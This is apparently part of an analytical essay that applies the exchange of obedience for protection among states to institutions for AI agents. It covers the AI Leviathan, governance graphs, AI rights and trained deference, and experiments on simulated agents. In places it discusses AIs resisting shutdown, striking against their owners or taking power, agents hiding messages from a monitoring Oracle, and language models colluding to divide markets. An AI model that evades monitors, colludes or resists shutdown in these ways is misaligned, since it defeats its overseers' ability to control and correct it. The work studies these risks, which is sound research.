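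Since 2025, the United States has given its allies several reasons to doubt its protection. In *Is Trump reshaping the world order?* (2026), Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, notes that President Trump talked of taking Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member, and threatened European allies with tariffs. In its strategy documents, his administration presents the United States more as a mediator between Europe and Russia than as a member of an alliance, and it wants Europe to deter Russia largely on its own.

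In *Dual Collapse*, Musgrave predicts that no partner will join the United States in a project that takes longer than one presidential term. He separates this loss of reliability from the changes in American democracy, because a fully democratic government could also have decided to withdraw. If he is right, a new president would not be enough to restore trust, since allies would still have to worry about the next election.

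Allies also became less willing to help. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fighting Without Friends*, the United Kingdom at first refused to let American forces use the base on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, for strikes on Iran in 2026. Spain closed its airspace to American fighters and refuelling aircraft, and France, Italy and Greece restricted overflights, as did neutral Austria and Switzerland. British and Canadian officers stopped sharing some intelligence or attached conditions to it, because they considered American attacks on civilians in the Caribbean illegal.

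The intelligence officers objected to how the United States was using its power, so not all of these refusals are signs that allies expect it to desert them. An ally that refuses may also still accept American authority in other matters. But access to bases is one of the main things a protector gets in return for its promises, and a protector that can no longer count on it has less reason to go on protecting.

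Some states are also making security arrangements that don't include the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a defence pact between Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and an agreement between France and the United Kingdom to cooperate on nuclear weapons to deter Russia.

### Why allies are spending more

The latest figures on military spending seem at first to match what the theory predicts when a protector loses credibility. SIPRI reports that military spending in Europe, including Russia and Ukraine, rose by 14 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $864 billion. The average European state spent 3.2 per cent of GDP. Spending by NATO's European members rose faster than at any time since 1953, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026).

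| Country | Change in spending, 2024–25 | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +59% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Spain | +50% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Denmark | +46% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Germany | +24% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Poland | +23% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Canada | +23% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Japan | +9.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| South Korea | +2.6% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| France | +1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | −2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

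Loss of trust is only one possible cause, however. SIPRI's researchers attribute Europe's increase mainly to the war in Ukraine and to uncertainty about American guarantees. In their press release of the same month, they attribute the rise among NATO's European members to the pursuit of self-reliance and to American pressure to spend more. A European government could therefore be arming because it fears Russia, doubts the United States, or is responding to American pressure.

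Fear of Russia explains a lot about which countries spend the most. Poland and Latvia, which both border Russia, had the highest spending shares in NATO. DW reports that many European governments fear that Russia could threaten countries beyond Ukraine. But that fear explains less well which countries increased their spending most in 2025. Of the world's forty biggest spenders, Belgium and Spain had the largest percentage increases, and both are far from Russia.

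American demands better explain defence spending in Belgium and Spain. NATO had agreed in 2014 that members should spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence by 2024, and Belgium and Spain barely reached that level in 2025. In June 2025, after further American pressure, the members adopted a target of 5 per cent by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent of GDP must go to core military spending, and the rest can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure.

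How governments count their defence spending can help show whether they are arming to obey their protector or because they fear attack. Italy reportedly tried to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily as defence spending. Relabelling a bridge may satisfy a protector that checks the accounts, but it does nothing to stop an invasion, so a government arming purely out of fear would have no reason to do it. Taiwan also seems to be responding partly to a demand. After Trump called on it to spend 10 per cent of GDP on defence, its government pledged to aim for 5 per cent by 2030, although Chinese military exercises around the island had already given it a strong reason to spend more.

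The effect of lost trust is the hardest to isolate. Japan, whose main worries are China and North Korea, now spends its largest share of GDP on its military since 1958. A SIPRI researcher says growing uncertainty about American support is one reason Japan, Australia and the Philippines are spending more, but he also cites regional tensions and American pressure. France and the United Kingdom, which have their own nuclear weapons and so depend less on American ones, barely increased their spending or even cut it. We would expect this if distrust mattered, but both countries may simply be short of money.

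The causes also affect each other. An ally may obey a demand for more spending because it fears that the United States will leave if it refuses. In Hurd's terms, the ally would then be obeying out of fear or self-interest, not because it thinks the demand is legitimate. The invasion of Ukraine makes American protection more valuable and any doubt about it more alarming.

The causes would be easier to tell apart if one changed while the others stayed the same. If a later president convincingly reassured the allies, and they cut their plans even though Russia was as dangerous as before and the target remained, distrust would have been important. What the allies buy may also help show their motives. Pifer expects a Europe that relies less on the United States to buy more European weapons and fewer American ones, whereas an ally that mainly wanted to please Washington would presumably buy American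 weapons.

For now, the figures are weak evidence that the exchange has failed. If a protector orders its subordinates to arm, their spending will rise even if they trust it completely. Similarly, if a marketplace operator required every AI agent to keep backup machines, the number of machines would not show whether the agents trusted the operator.

### Whether burden-sharing can repair the exchange

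Many American officials see higher defense spending by allies as the remedy. The protector should be more willing to stay if its allies take over part of the work. If allies can handle the early stage of an attack alone, the protector also has more forces available for other emergencies.

South Korea has accepted a bargain of this kind. According to Perry World House's *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea*, Seoul agreed to spend more on defence, buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030, and take the leading role in the peninsula's conventional defence. In return, the United States reaffirmed its nuclear protection and endorsed South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. It also promised to support civil uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel, the technology it had forced Park to give up fifty years earlier. The report leaves open whether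 this will keep the alliance together or move the region towards a different nuclear future.

Pifer is more pessimistic about Europe, arguing that if it becomes better able to defend itself, it may be less willing to meet American wishes, for example in dealing with China. If so, burden-sharing would lower the protector's costs but also make its allies less obedient. Both sides could still benefit, though they would be more equal partners and the protector would have less authority.

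Burden-sharing also does little to reduce arming, which is the goal in applying it to AI agents. SIPRI's figures imply that American military spending fell by roughly $80 billion in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Spending in Central and Western Europe rose by about the same amount. The American reduction may not last, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. In the arming model, agents pay the protector a levy and need fewer arms of their own. But NATO members make much of their contribution by arming themselves, so even if burden-sharing repaired the alliance, they would have more weapons than before.

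### Conditions for a durable exchange

The cases suggest four conditions for a lasting exchange: the protector can help, it restrains itself, subordinates believe its promises, and they can object to what it does. Since most of these cases are failures, they are better evidence of what can break an exchange than of what is enough to preserve one.

A protector needs enough capacity to handle several emergencies at once. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the United States probably used more than a quarter of its Tomahawk missiles and half of its stocks for two missile defence systems in seven weeks of war with Iran. The United States also moved equipment from Korea to the Middle East. A protector of AI agents could have the same difficulty if it had only enough staff to deal with one hijacked account an hour and an attacker hijacked fifty.

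A protector's credibility seems to depend more on what it does than on how its commitments are worded. Park had a treaty throughout the 1970s, but the troop withdrawals alarmed him and the show of force in 1976 impressed him. How a protector treats one subordinate also affects the others. Sohn (2026) points out that if the United States responded cautiously to Russian nuclear threats in Europe, South Korea and Japan might wonder whether it would do the same in Asia. A strong nuclear response in Asia could alarm Europeans. A protector therefore can't always reassure everyone with the same action.

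Restraint matters because a protector is usually strong enough to threaten the states it protects. The Soviet Union's partners feared it more than the enemy it was supposed to protect them from, and an American president who talks of taking Greenland gives Denmark a similar reason to seek protection elsewhere. A protector also needs enough authority to restrain its subordinates, as Germany's experience in 1914 suggests.

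Subordinates who can object can resist one command without leaving. Spain could close its airspace in 2026 and remain in NATO, whereas Hungary had no such choice in 1956. A protector can also learn from objections that it is losing acceptance while it still has time to change course. But subordinates can usually object safely only if they have other possible partners or, like England's medieval barons, some arms of their own.

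## Institutions proposed for populations of AI agents

Protecting a state mainly means helping it against invaders. An AI agent has no borders, so a protector would have to secure other things for it. Suppose a shipping company's agent books freight on a network shared with nine agents that belong to other owners. It needs a budget and computing time that no other agent can use up. It also needs somebody to stop the others from taking over its accounts, and to restore them quickly if one succeeds. When it has paid for space on a ship, it needs a way to make the seller deliver. If two agents claim the same container, somebody has to decide between them.

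In return, the agent would give up some of its freedom to look after itself. It would have to let the protector inspect its machines, keep its reserves below a limit, pay a levy and accept rulings that go against it. Above all, it could no longer retaliate on its own, because a network where every agent punishes its own attackers is much like one without a protector. The agent's owner bears most of these burdens and also gets most of the benefits.

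Researchers have proposed several institutions for AI agents, most of them with rules and some way of enforcing them. In an exchange, agents obey in return for protection, so they have a reason to stop obeying if the protector stops helping them. Rules and penalties alone don't create such an exchange. For example, a car park can fine drivers for staying too long without promising to guard their cars.

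### A coalition that restrains its strongest member

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contains the proposal closest to Hobbes, an "AI Leviathan" named after his book. Hendrycks describes it as a group of AI agents that delegate their power in exchange for protection and order, and people can belong to it too.

The idea draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how weaker members of human groups join forces to stop the strongest from ruling them. Capuchin monkeys live under a dominant male who eats first. Humans can resist such a ruler more easily, partly because a slight person with a pistol can defeat someone much stronger. Similarly, many AIs together could stop another AI from seizing too much control, even if it were stronger than each of them.

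Authority in this arrangement belongs to the coalition as a whole. The coalition protects its members from would-be rulers, and each member has a reason to comply because the others would otherwise act against it. Hendrycks says less about how the coalition would discover a breach. He wants people to build technical infrastructure early so that AIs with different objectives can cooperate transparently. By contrast, the internet's designers didn't plan for security, and decades of patches haven't fully made up for it.

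He admits that the coalition would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined. Suppose ten agents have power in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The nine weaker agents together have 1.93 times as much power as the strongest, so they can probably restrain it. But if each agent has only half as much power as the one above it, the nine together have slightly less than the strongest, and adding more agents in the same pattern would never change this. Even a coalition with more power might not find an effective way to destroy an AI with few vulnerabilities.

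The coalition could also fail because its members leave the work to each other. An agent that helps restrain a rebel takes a risk, while all the members benefit. People in experiments by Gross and colleagues overcame this free-riding problem by handing their power to punish to a few willing members. An AI Leviathan might need to do the same, but its members would then have to guard against the few who held that power.

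Another weakness is that a coalition able to restrain any AI may also be able to turn against humans. Hendrycks says this would be catastrophic, so he concludes that the coalition can't be fully independent of people. But he sees little that people could offer advanced AIs to keep them cooperative. Some partnerships in nature are very unequal. The algae inside a coral, for example, can pass on as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they produce in return for shelter and the compounds they need. Developers might create a similar dependence artificially, for example by designing AIs that work properly only if people are doing well. But AIs without this restriction would be more efficient, so he expects competition to erode it eventually. He still thinks a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

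AIs might also create a protector without anyone's permission. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein imagines them first striking against the companies that employ them, then pooling money for research and making joint decisions by some kind of vote. They might then fund a police force to protect them from rogue AIs and people, and later tax other AIs by threatening force. This is very nearly the exchange that Lake describes among states. But Goldstein presents it as one way AIs could become strong enough to go to war with humanity, because the police force might grow until it could resist small states. People could have good reason to fear such an authority even if the AIs considered it entirely legitimate.

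### The governance graph

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an institution outside the agents to make breaking the rules unprofitable, whatever the agents' goals are, rather than relying on agents to defend one another. The institution is built around a governance graph, a map of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another.

A public document called the manifest sets out the rules. Each rule states whom it applies to, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. For example, an agent must not hold more than 20 spare machines while another agent is waiting for one, or else it moves to a worse standing. A program called the Oracle checks logs of what the agents do and write against the manifest, and another called the Controller imposes the penalties. The system records every step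 so that auditors can check it.

Pierucci and colleagues sketch a version with four standings. With some invented details, it might work like this on the freight agent's network:

| Standing | What the agent may do | Next violation | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Use machines and reserve them in advance | Moves it to Warning | – |
| Warning | Use machines but not reserve them | Moves it to Fined | Ten days without a violation |
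| Fined | The same, after paying 30 credits | Moves it to Suspended | Lending machines to agents that need them |
| Suspended | Finish the jobs it has started | – | A formal review |

Suppose the freight agent earns 10 extra credits by taking 30 spare machines while other agents are waiting. The Oracle finds the machines in the log, and the Controller moves the agent to Warning. If the agent then commits no violations for ten days, it gets its full rights back. If it hoards again, it pays the fine, and a third violation leads to suspension.

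The penalties have to be large enough. If *G* is the most an agent can gain by breaking a rule and *S* is what the penalty costs it, Pierucci and colleagues require that *S* > *G*. This is enough if the Oracle detects every violation. If it detects only a proportion *p* of them, the average penalty has to exceed the gain:

$$pS > G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad S > \frac{G}{p}$$

If a violation gains an agent 10 credits, the penalty must exceed 20 credits if the Oracle detects half of all violations, and 50 if it detects a fifth.

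A warning also has to cost the agent something. If the freight agent doesn't mind losing its reservations, it can hoard for a day, behave for ten days, and hoard again, gaining 10 credits every eleven days without ever paying a fine. Pierucci and colleagues recommend testing graphs for such "zero-cost cycles". If losing its reservations costs the agent 2 credits a day, a warning costs it 20 credits over the ten days, and the cycle is no longer profitable as long as the Oracle is reliable.

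A simpler graph could have only two standings, Active and Suspended. It would be easier for agents to understand and for auditors to check, but it would punish a small mistake as severely as systematic abuse. A very elaborate graph could make finer distinctions, but designers would have more penalties and time limits to get right with each added standing.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that their approach scales better than checking the agents themselves. Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together, so an inspector would have to examine every pair, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Under their approach, the inspector verifies a graph once, however many agents use it, and only the monitoring grows with the number of agents. This is probably too optimistic, because the penalty has to exceed the largest possible gain, and a thousand agents that collude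 may have more to gain than two.

Kolt (2025) warns more generally, in *Governing AI Agents*, that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. The graph partly avoids the interpretation problem, because the Oracle judges what agents do, not why. But Pierucci and colleagues themselves note that agents can hide messages in prices or product descriptions, which would look innocent in a log. Speed is also a problem. If hoarding earned 10 credits a minute and the Oracle read the log once an hour, an agent could make 600 credits before it received a warning that cost it 20.

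The agents comply because of the penalties, not because they accept anyone's right to rule. Pierucci and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that AIs reliably have anything like the moral commitment and concern for reputation that also support human institutions. If they are right, a protector of AI agents can't count on legitimacy to reduce the number of inspections it needs. A companion paper tests the graph in simulated markets.

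The graph can still protect agents, since every agent is safer if the manifest forbids hijacking and the Controller enforces the ban. But the freight agent has to obey the limit on spare machines whether or not this protection works. The operator could stop policing hijackers altogether and still fine hoarders. One remedy would be to write rules for the operator in the same format. The operator would have to restore a hijacked account within a minute, and if it didn't, the limit on spare machines would lapse until it did.

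### Appeals and accountable operators

If the Controller makes a mistake, the freight agent's owner needs some way to challenge it. Törnberg, whose journal for AI researchers came up earlier, includes this among seven principles for institutions of AI agents, which he published in November 2026:

- Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. A research agent, for instance, would have to earn credits by reviewing papers before its operator could submit one.
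- Those who hold authority should be accountable for their decisions, and others should be able to contest them.
- An institution should separate tasks that need different kinds of judgment, such as deciding whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves.
- Judgments should come from diverse and independent sources.
- An institution should reward criticism and correct its mistakes.
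- People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and let agents work out how to pursue the goals.
- Designers should watch how the rules work in practice and revise them.

Suppose the Controller suspends the freight agent for attacking a rival, but its owner says a faulty program sent the commands. Under Törnberg's principles, there would be a record of the decision and the reasons for it, and an independent panel could overturn it. The choice of reviewers matters. If three reviewers each make a mistake in 10 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is wrong in

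$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 per cent of cases. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the two extra reviewers are useless. Törnberg therefore recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models.

Appeals would also help a protector keep its subordinates, just as states are more likely to stay under a protector that lets them object. An owner who can get a wrongful suspension overturned has less reason to build up spare machines outside the protector's reach.

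Holding the agents themselves accountable would be difficult because, after a suspension, an owner could delete the freight agent and start a copy with a clean record. Törnberg wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable, with records of what each agent did and which model it used. The new copy could then inherit its operator's bad record, and the operator could pay the fine.

Törnberg points out weaknesses in his own suggestions. Agents may write superficial reviews to earn credits, or collude to approve each other's work. If good past performance earns an agent more authority, power may gather in the hands of established reviewers. Appeals can repeat the bias of the original decision if the people or agents who hear them aren't really independent. He proposes comparing rules in experiments with matched populations of agents, rather than assuming that rules that work for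 people will work for AIs.

Under his first principle, agents contribute work in exchange for access to a shared resource, not for security. An institution could adapt this to protection by requiring operators to report attacks promptly if they want help when their own agents are attacked. As they stand, the principles mostly concern how to keep an existing authority honest and useful.

### Property and contract rights for AIs

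*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) deals more with conflict between AIs and people than with conflict among AIs. Under present law, an AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and the police and courts would side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein call this a state of nature because the AI has no legal protection. They consider AIs with roughly human abilities, goals that differ from people's, and enough understanding to plan around what people will do. People can reliably control weaker AIs, while much stronger ones might not need anything from people.

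They represent the situation as a game. A human "attack" includes switching an AI off or retraining it, and an AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side stays peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

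Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't solve this. They already expect people to switch them off, so a further penalty adds little, just as a fine would hardly deter a prisoner awaiting execution.

Salib and Goldstein next consider laws that protect AIs from the worst treatment, such as deletion, but still let people make them work. This part of their article is the closest to an exchange of obedience for protection. Suppose the protection gives obedient AIs *t* units and takes the same amount from people. AIs prefer obeying to attacking if *t* is more than 1,000. People get 5,000 − *t* from making the AIs work and 3,000 from leaving them alone, so they prefer making them work if *t* is less than 2,000. Salib and Goldstein set *t* at 1,500, which gives AIs 1,500 and people 3,500. Both do better than they would in a war.

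But this peace oddly depends on people exploiting the AIs. If people became kinder and left them alone, the AIs would gain most by attacking. The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 units instead of 5,000, no value of *t* works, because it would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because everything the law gives them is taken from people. If people expect AIs to become stronger, people may be tempted to attack before that happens.

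This is a serious objection to an exchange in which protection is only a burden to the protector. It applies less to the protector in the arming model, which creates wealth by making arms unnecessary and loses its levy if it breaks its promise.

Salib and Goldstein's own solution also depends on creating wealth. They would give AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue those who wrongfully harm them, as corporations can already do. An AI might sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing time for its own goals. Without a court to enforce the deal, neither side could safely go first. In one of their examples, a buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and the price is 3. An enforceable sale leaves each with 3 units instead of 1.

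No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue. But many small contracts could give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Suppose, in a simplified calculation, that trade brings each side *g* units a year for as long as peace lasts, and that each side multiplies the value of every further year by δ. If the other side is peaceful, peace is worth more than attacking when

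$$3000 + \frac{g}{1-\delta} > 5000, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g > 2000(1-\delta)$$

For peace to be worth keeping, trade has to bring each side more than 200 units a year if δ = 0.9, and more than 1,000 if δ = 0.5. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, so in this simplified version each side also has to believe that the other finds peace worth keeping.

Under this proposal, courts hold the authority. Anyone harmed by a broken contract can sue, and the court can take property from the party at fault. AIs would comply because they would want to keep trading and would have something to lose. Penalties might therefore work against an AI that owns property, even though they are useless against one that expects to be deleted.

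Such rights could also protect AIs from each other, although Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player. For example, an agent that no company controls could sue a rival that hijacked its machines, though the court would act only after the hijacking.

Hendrycks opposes giving AIs rights for the next several decades. He expects competition to favour selfish AIs, and he wants people to remain free to decide which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein think this freedom gives an AI a reason to fight. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can reliably switch AIs off. If they can, granting rights would give up a valuable form of control, but if they can't, withholding rights may provoke a conflict over a power they don't really have.

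Another objection is that people may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs could gain from trading with people even if the AIs are better at every task. Suppose an AI earns 100 credits an hour by designing chips and could earn 5 by checking deliveries. If a person will check them for 3, the AI should hire the person and keep designing chips. This works only while the AI's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for 2 credits an hour, it will use the copy unless the person accepts less than 2. Salib and Goldstein expect profitable trade to last much longer than many people think, but even lasting trade could be worth too little to keep the peace.

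Shifts in power could also break the bargain. Goldstein argues in his paper on war that growing AI capabilities will make it hard for either side to trust a deal, because both can expect the terms to change. In their joint article, Salib and Goldstein reply that this danger comes from arrangements in which one side gains only what the other loses, whereas trade makes both sides richer. This reply is only partly convincing. Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war, and Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of a war fought to forestall a rising rival.

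In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib discusses whether companies could profitably build AIs that have rights. A company that spends billions on an AI presumably wants to keep the AI's earnings. It might lend the AI the cost of its training and collect repayments, but it would probably make more by owning the AI outright, so few companies would volunteer to build AIs with rights.

Secure property rights might also lead AIs to arm themselves less while their total resources grew. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs with these rights would be less likely to use their wealth against people than one might fear.

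### Deference instilled by training

AI companies already try to make their models obedient by writing documents that describe how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) instructs its models to follow a chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this chain includes the document itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly explains how the company wants them to act and why.

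The company trains the model to defer before the model has received anything or could turn down an offer, so the model doesn't obey in return for protection. Even complete obedience would therefore be no evidence that exchanging protection for obedience works.

Training has advantages over the other proposals. It doesn't need a coalition, a court or penalties, and it can influence an agent's behavior even where no monitor can observe it. It could also reduce the number of inspections needed in a governance graph by giving agents even a partial sense of duty.

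OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. It has published tests of how well its models comply, but they cover only text and leave out agentic settings, where it measures compliance internally. There is therefore the least public evidence about the kind of system that might accumulate machines or hijack accounts. Pierucci and colleagues add that training gives an agent rules without consequences for breaking them, and that the agent may override them when they conflict with its goals.

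Even perfect training wouldn't end the anarchy among agents with different owners, because the owners would still want incompatible things. A developer could become a common authority for all agents that run on its models by forbidding those models to attack one another. Its authority wouldn't cover agents from other developers unless the developers agreed on shared rules or trained their models to defer to the same marketplace operator.

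Training agents to obey unconditionally also removes a check on the protector. In Lake's account, subordinates can withdraw their recognition from a protector that stops helping them. Without that check, the agents' owners or the public would have to notice the failure and respond to it. This oversight is even more important if the protector abuses its power.

### Which proposals exchange security for obedience

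| Proposal | Who holds authority | What agents receive | How the authority finds and punishes breaches | Why agents comply | Security for obedience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leviathan (Hendrycks) | The coalition, ideally with people in it | Protection from any agent that seeks to dominate | Members watch and restrain each other; details open | They need the others' protection and fear their opposition | Yes |
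| Governance graph (Pierucci and colleagues) | Whoever writes and runs the rules | A chance to regain lost rights; safety only if the rules forbid attacks | Programs read logs and impose penalties | Breaking rules doesn't pay | No, only rules and penalties |
| Seven principles (Törnberg) | People set goals; agents may hold delegated authority | Access to shared resources, and appeals | Reviews, public records and accountable operators | Access depends on contributing | No, access for contributions |
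| Private-law rights (Salib and Goldstein) | Courts | Property, enforceable contracts and the right to sue | Injured parties sue; courts award damages | Trade is profitable and they have property to lose | Partly |
| Trained deference (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The developer, then those it authorises | Nothing in return for obeying | Tests and further training | Training has made them inclined to | No |

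The AI Leviathan most closely resembles the exchange among states but is the least developed proposal. Nobody has specified how much power its members would hand over, or how they could get it back if the coalition failed to protect them. The governance graph has precise rules and penalties, but the authority owes the agents very little.

Private-law rights are partly an exchange, in which AIs would get legal security in return for obeying the law, but Salib and Goldstein expect peace to depend mostly on the profits of trade. An AI might respect contracts for the profits alone, even if it thought the courts had no right to judge it.

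An ordinary contract could supply much of what the governance graph lacks without giving AIs new rights. The shipping company can already sign one with the network's operator. The company would accept inspections and a limit on its agent's spare machines, and in return the operator would promise to restore hijacked accounts within a minute and pay compensation if it was late. If the operator repeatedly failed, the company could sue, or cancel the contract and let its agent keep more spare machines.

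## Experiments with artificial agents under rules and rulers

Coalitions of AIs and courts for AIs do not exist yet, so nobody can observe how they would work. But since 2019 researchers have built small simulated worlds in which artificial agents rob, trade, vote and collude, and have put some of these agents under a ruler or enforced rules. The agents obeyed in several of these worlds, but that alone is weak evidence that they were exchanging obedience for protection, since they may have obeyed because somebody defeated them, fined them or told them to.

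### Four learning agents and a sovereign

In the Harvard thesis *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) had four agents compete for land on a board of 16 squares. Agents earned points for the land they held. An agent that invaded another's land gained 10 more points and the agent it invaded lost 25, so each invasion lowered the group's total by 15.

The agents learned by Q-learning and were not language models. Each kept an estimate of how much each action was worth in each situation and corrected it after every reward. Once a round, the four agents voted on whether to defer to a sovereign. If at least three voted to defer, the result bound all four, and none could invade until the next vote. Each agent also received a bonus, which Long gives as 10 points in one place and 15 in another. If the vote failed, each agent that had voted to defer lost 10 points.

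Voting for the sovereign was therefore a gamble on how the other three agents would vote. If exactly two of them also voted to defer, the agent's vote decided the outcome and earned it the bonus. If fewer did, the agent lost 10 points. If all three did, its vote made no difference.

Long also let the agents learn from each other's moves as if the moves were their own. Over 250,000 steps, invasions among these agents fell to zero, and they came to vote reliably for the sovereign. Ordinary Q-learners could hold the same vote and collect the same bonus, but they did not learn from the bonus, deferred only occasionally, and kept invading.

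A majority chose this authority, and it gave complete protection. But the rules almost guaranteed the fall in invasions, since agents that had deferred could not invade. The experiment mainly tested whether agents would learn to vote for the sovereign, and its design pushed them to do so. Even an agent that had voted against a successful sovereign updated its estimates as if it had voted in favour. Long ran each comparison only three times and never tested the vote, the bonus and the shared learning separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. The sovereign was also part of the game's software and could neither rob its subjects nor fail to protect them. Long suggested making it enforce its rules only some of the time, to see when the agents would go back to invading. In the arming model, this would mean lowering *q*, the agents' belief that the protection will hold.

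### Nine language models and a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang et al., 2024) used nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 units of food and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away, though none ever gave anything away.

The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its superior permanently. The superior could take as much of the victim's land and food as it liked, and was supposed to protect the victim against other robbers. When an agent conceded, any subordinates it had also came under the new superior.

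In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one of them by day 21. Dai and colleagues then varied the settings and compared what the agents did before and after a single ruler emerged, in 85 runs altogether:

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
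| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The ruler won its position by force. The instructions told agents that conceding made sense only after they had lost to the same robber many times, so obedience followed defeat. The defeats were largely a matter of luck. An agent's chance of winning a fight was

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

where *a* is its own strength and *b* its opponent's. Strengths varied around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even an agent that was stronger by 0.4, twice the standard deviation, would win only about 60 per cent of its fights.

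Some of the calm under the ruler also came from the rules. Subordinates could not attack or resist their superior, and the ruler gained no status by robbing them. The promise of protection probably explains little of the calm, because it covered only robbery by agents outside the group, and none were left once all nine had joined. A better comparison would have been a ruler that took food and land but promised nothing in return.

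The agents also could not arm themselves, because each agent's strength was fixed at the start. The experiment therefore measures how often agents attacked one another, but not how much they would have built up their ability to attack.

### Whether the models were repeating Hobbes

GPT-3.5's training text almost certainly included Hobbes's *Leviathan*, or at least many summaries of it. A model continuing a story about suspicious, quarrelsome agents might well reproduce Hobbes's ending, in which they all submit to a sovereign. Dai and colleagues did not test for this.

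The agents' instructions are a simpler explanation. The agents were told to be self-centred and suspicious, to put glory above self-preservation, and otherwise to wish for peace and fear violent death. Hobbes attributes much the same motives to people, and the instructions even included his word "commonwealth". Scarcity can't explain the robberies, because a day's farming on 10 units of land produced 5 units of food on average, enough for five days.

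When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to the more likely half of its responses, the agents did nothing except rob and resist, and a single ruler emerged late or not at all. This counts against the idea that the model was reproducing a memorised plot, because a memorised ending should appear most strongly under that restriction.

Agents that could remember more past events came under one ruler sooner, with a correlation of −0.38 between memory and the time taken. Those with the shortest memory took more than 90 days on average. This mainly suggests that the agents were following their instructions, which made conceding depend on remembered defeats. It may also be evidence that the model was not just repeating Hobbes, since that would not require it to remember its own defeats.

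Experimenters can test whether agents are reciting a script by changing the words. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, replaced political terms with neutral symbols in a different simulated world, and their agents competed for office as much as before. Experimenters could also test whether agents submit to a ruler who gives them nothing in return. Agents that still submitted would probably be following a script.

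### Written rules and enforced rules

Later experiments have better comparison conditions. In a companion to their proposal, Pierucci and colleagues tested the governance graph, their scheme of public rules and automatic penalties, on agents that ran competing firms. Each simulation was a Cournot market with two firms and two products, in which the firms chose how much to produce and prices fell as total output rose.

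The firms might collude because dividing the market can earn each of them more. Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus half the total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both firms compete in both products, each makes 40 units of each product, the price is 60, and each firm earns 1,600. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product and none of the other. The price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 at the buyers' expense. In an earlier study, language models learned to divide markets like this without anyone telling them to and without exchanging messages.

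Pierucci and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. They ran 90 markets without rules, 90 in which the agents' instructions forbade collusion but nobody enforced the ban, and 90 under the governance graph. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent for repeated violations.

| | No rules | Written rules only | Enforced rules |
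|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

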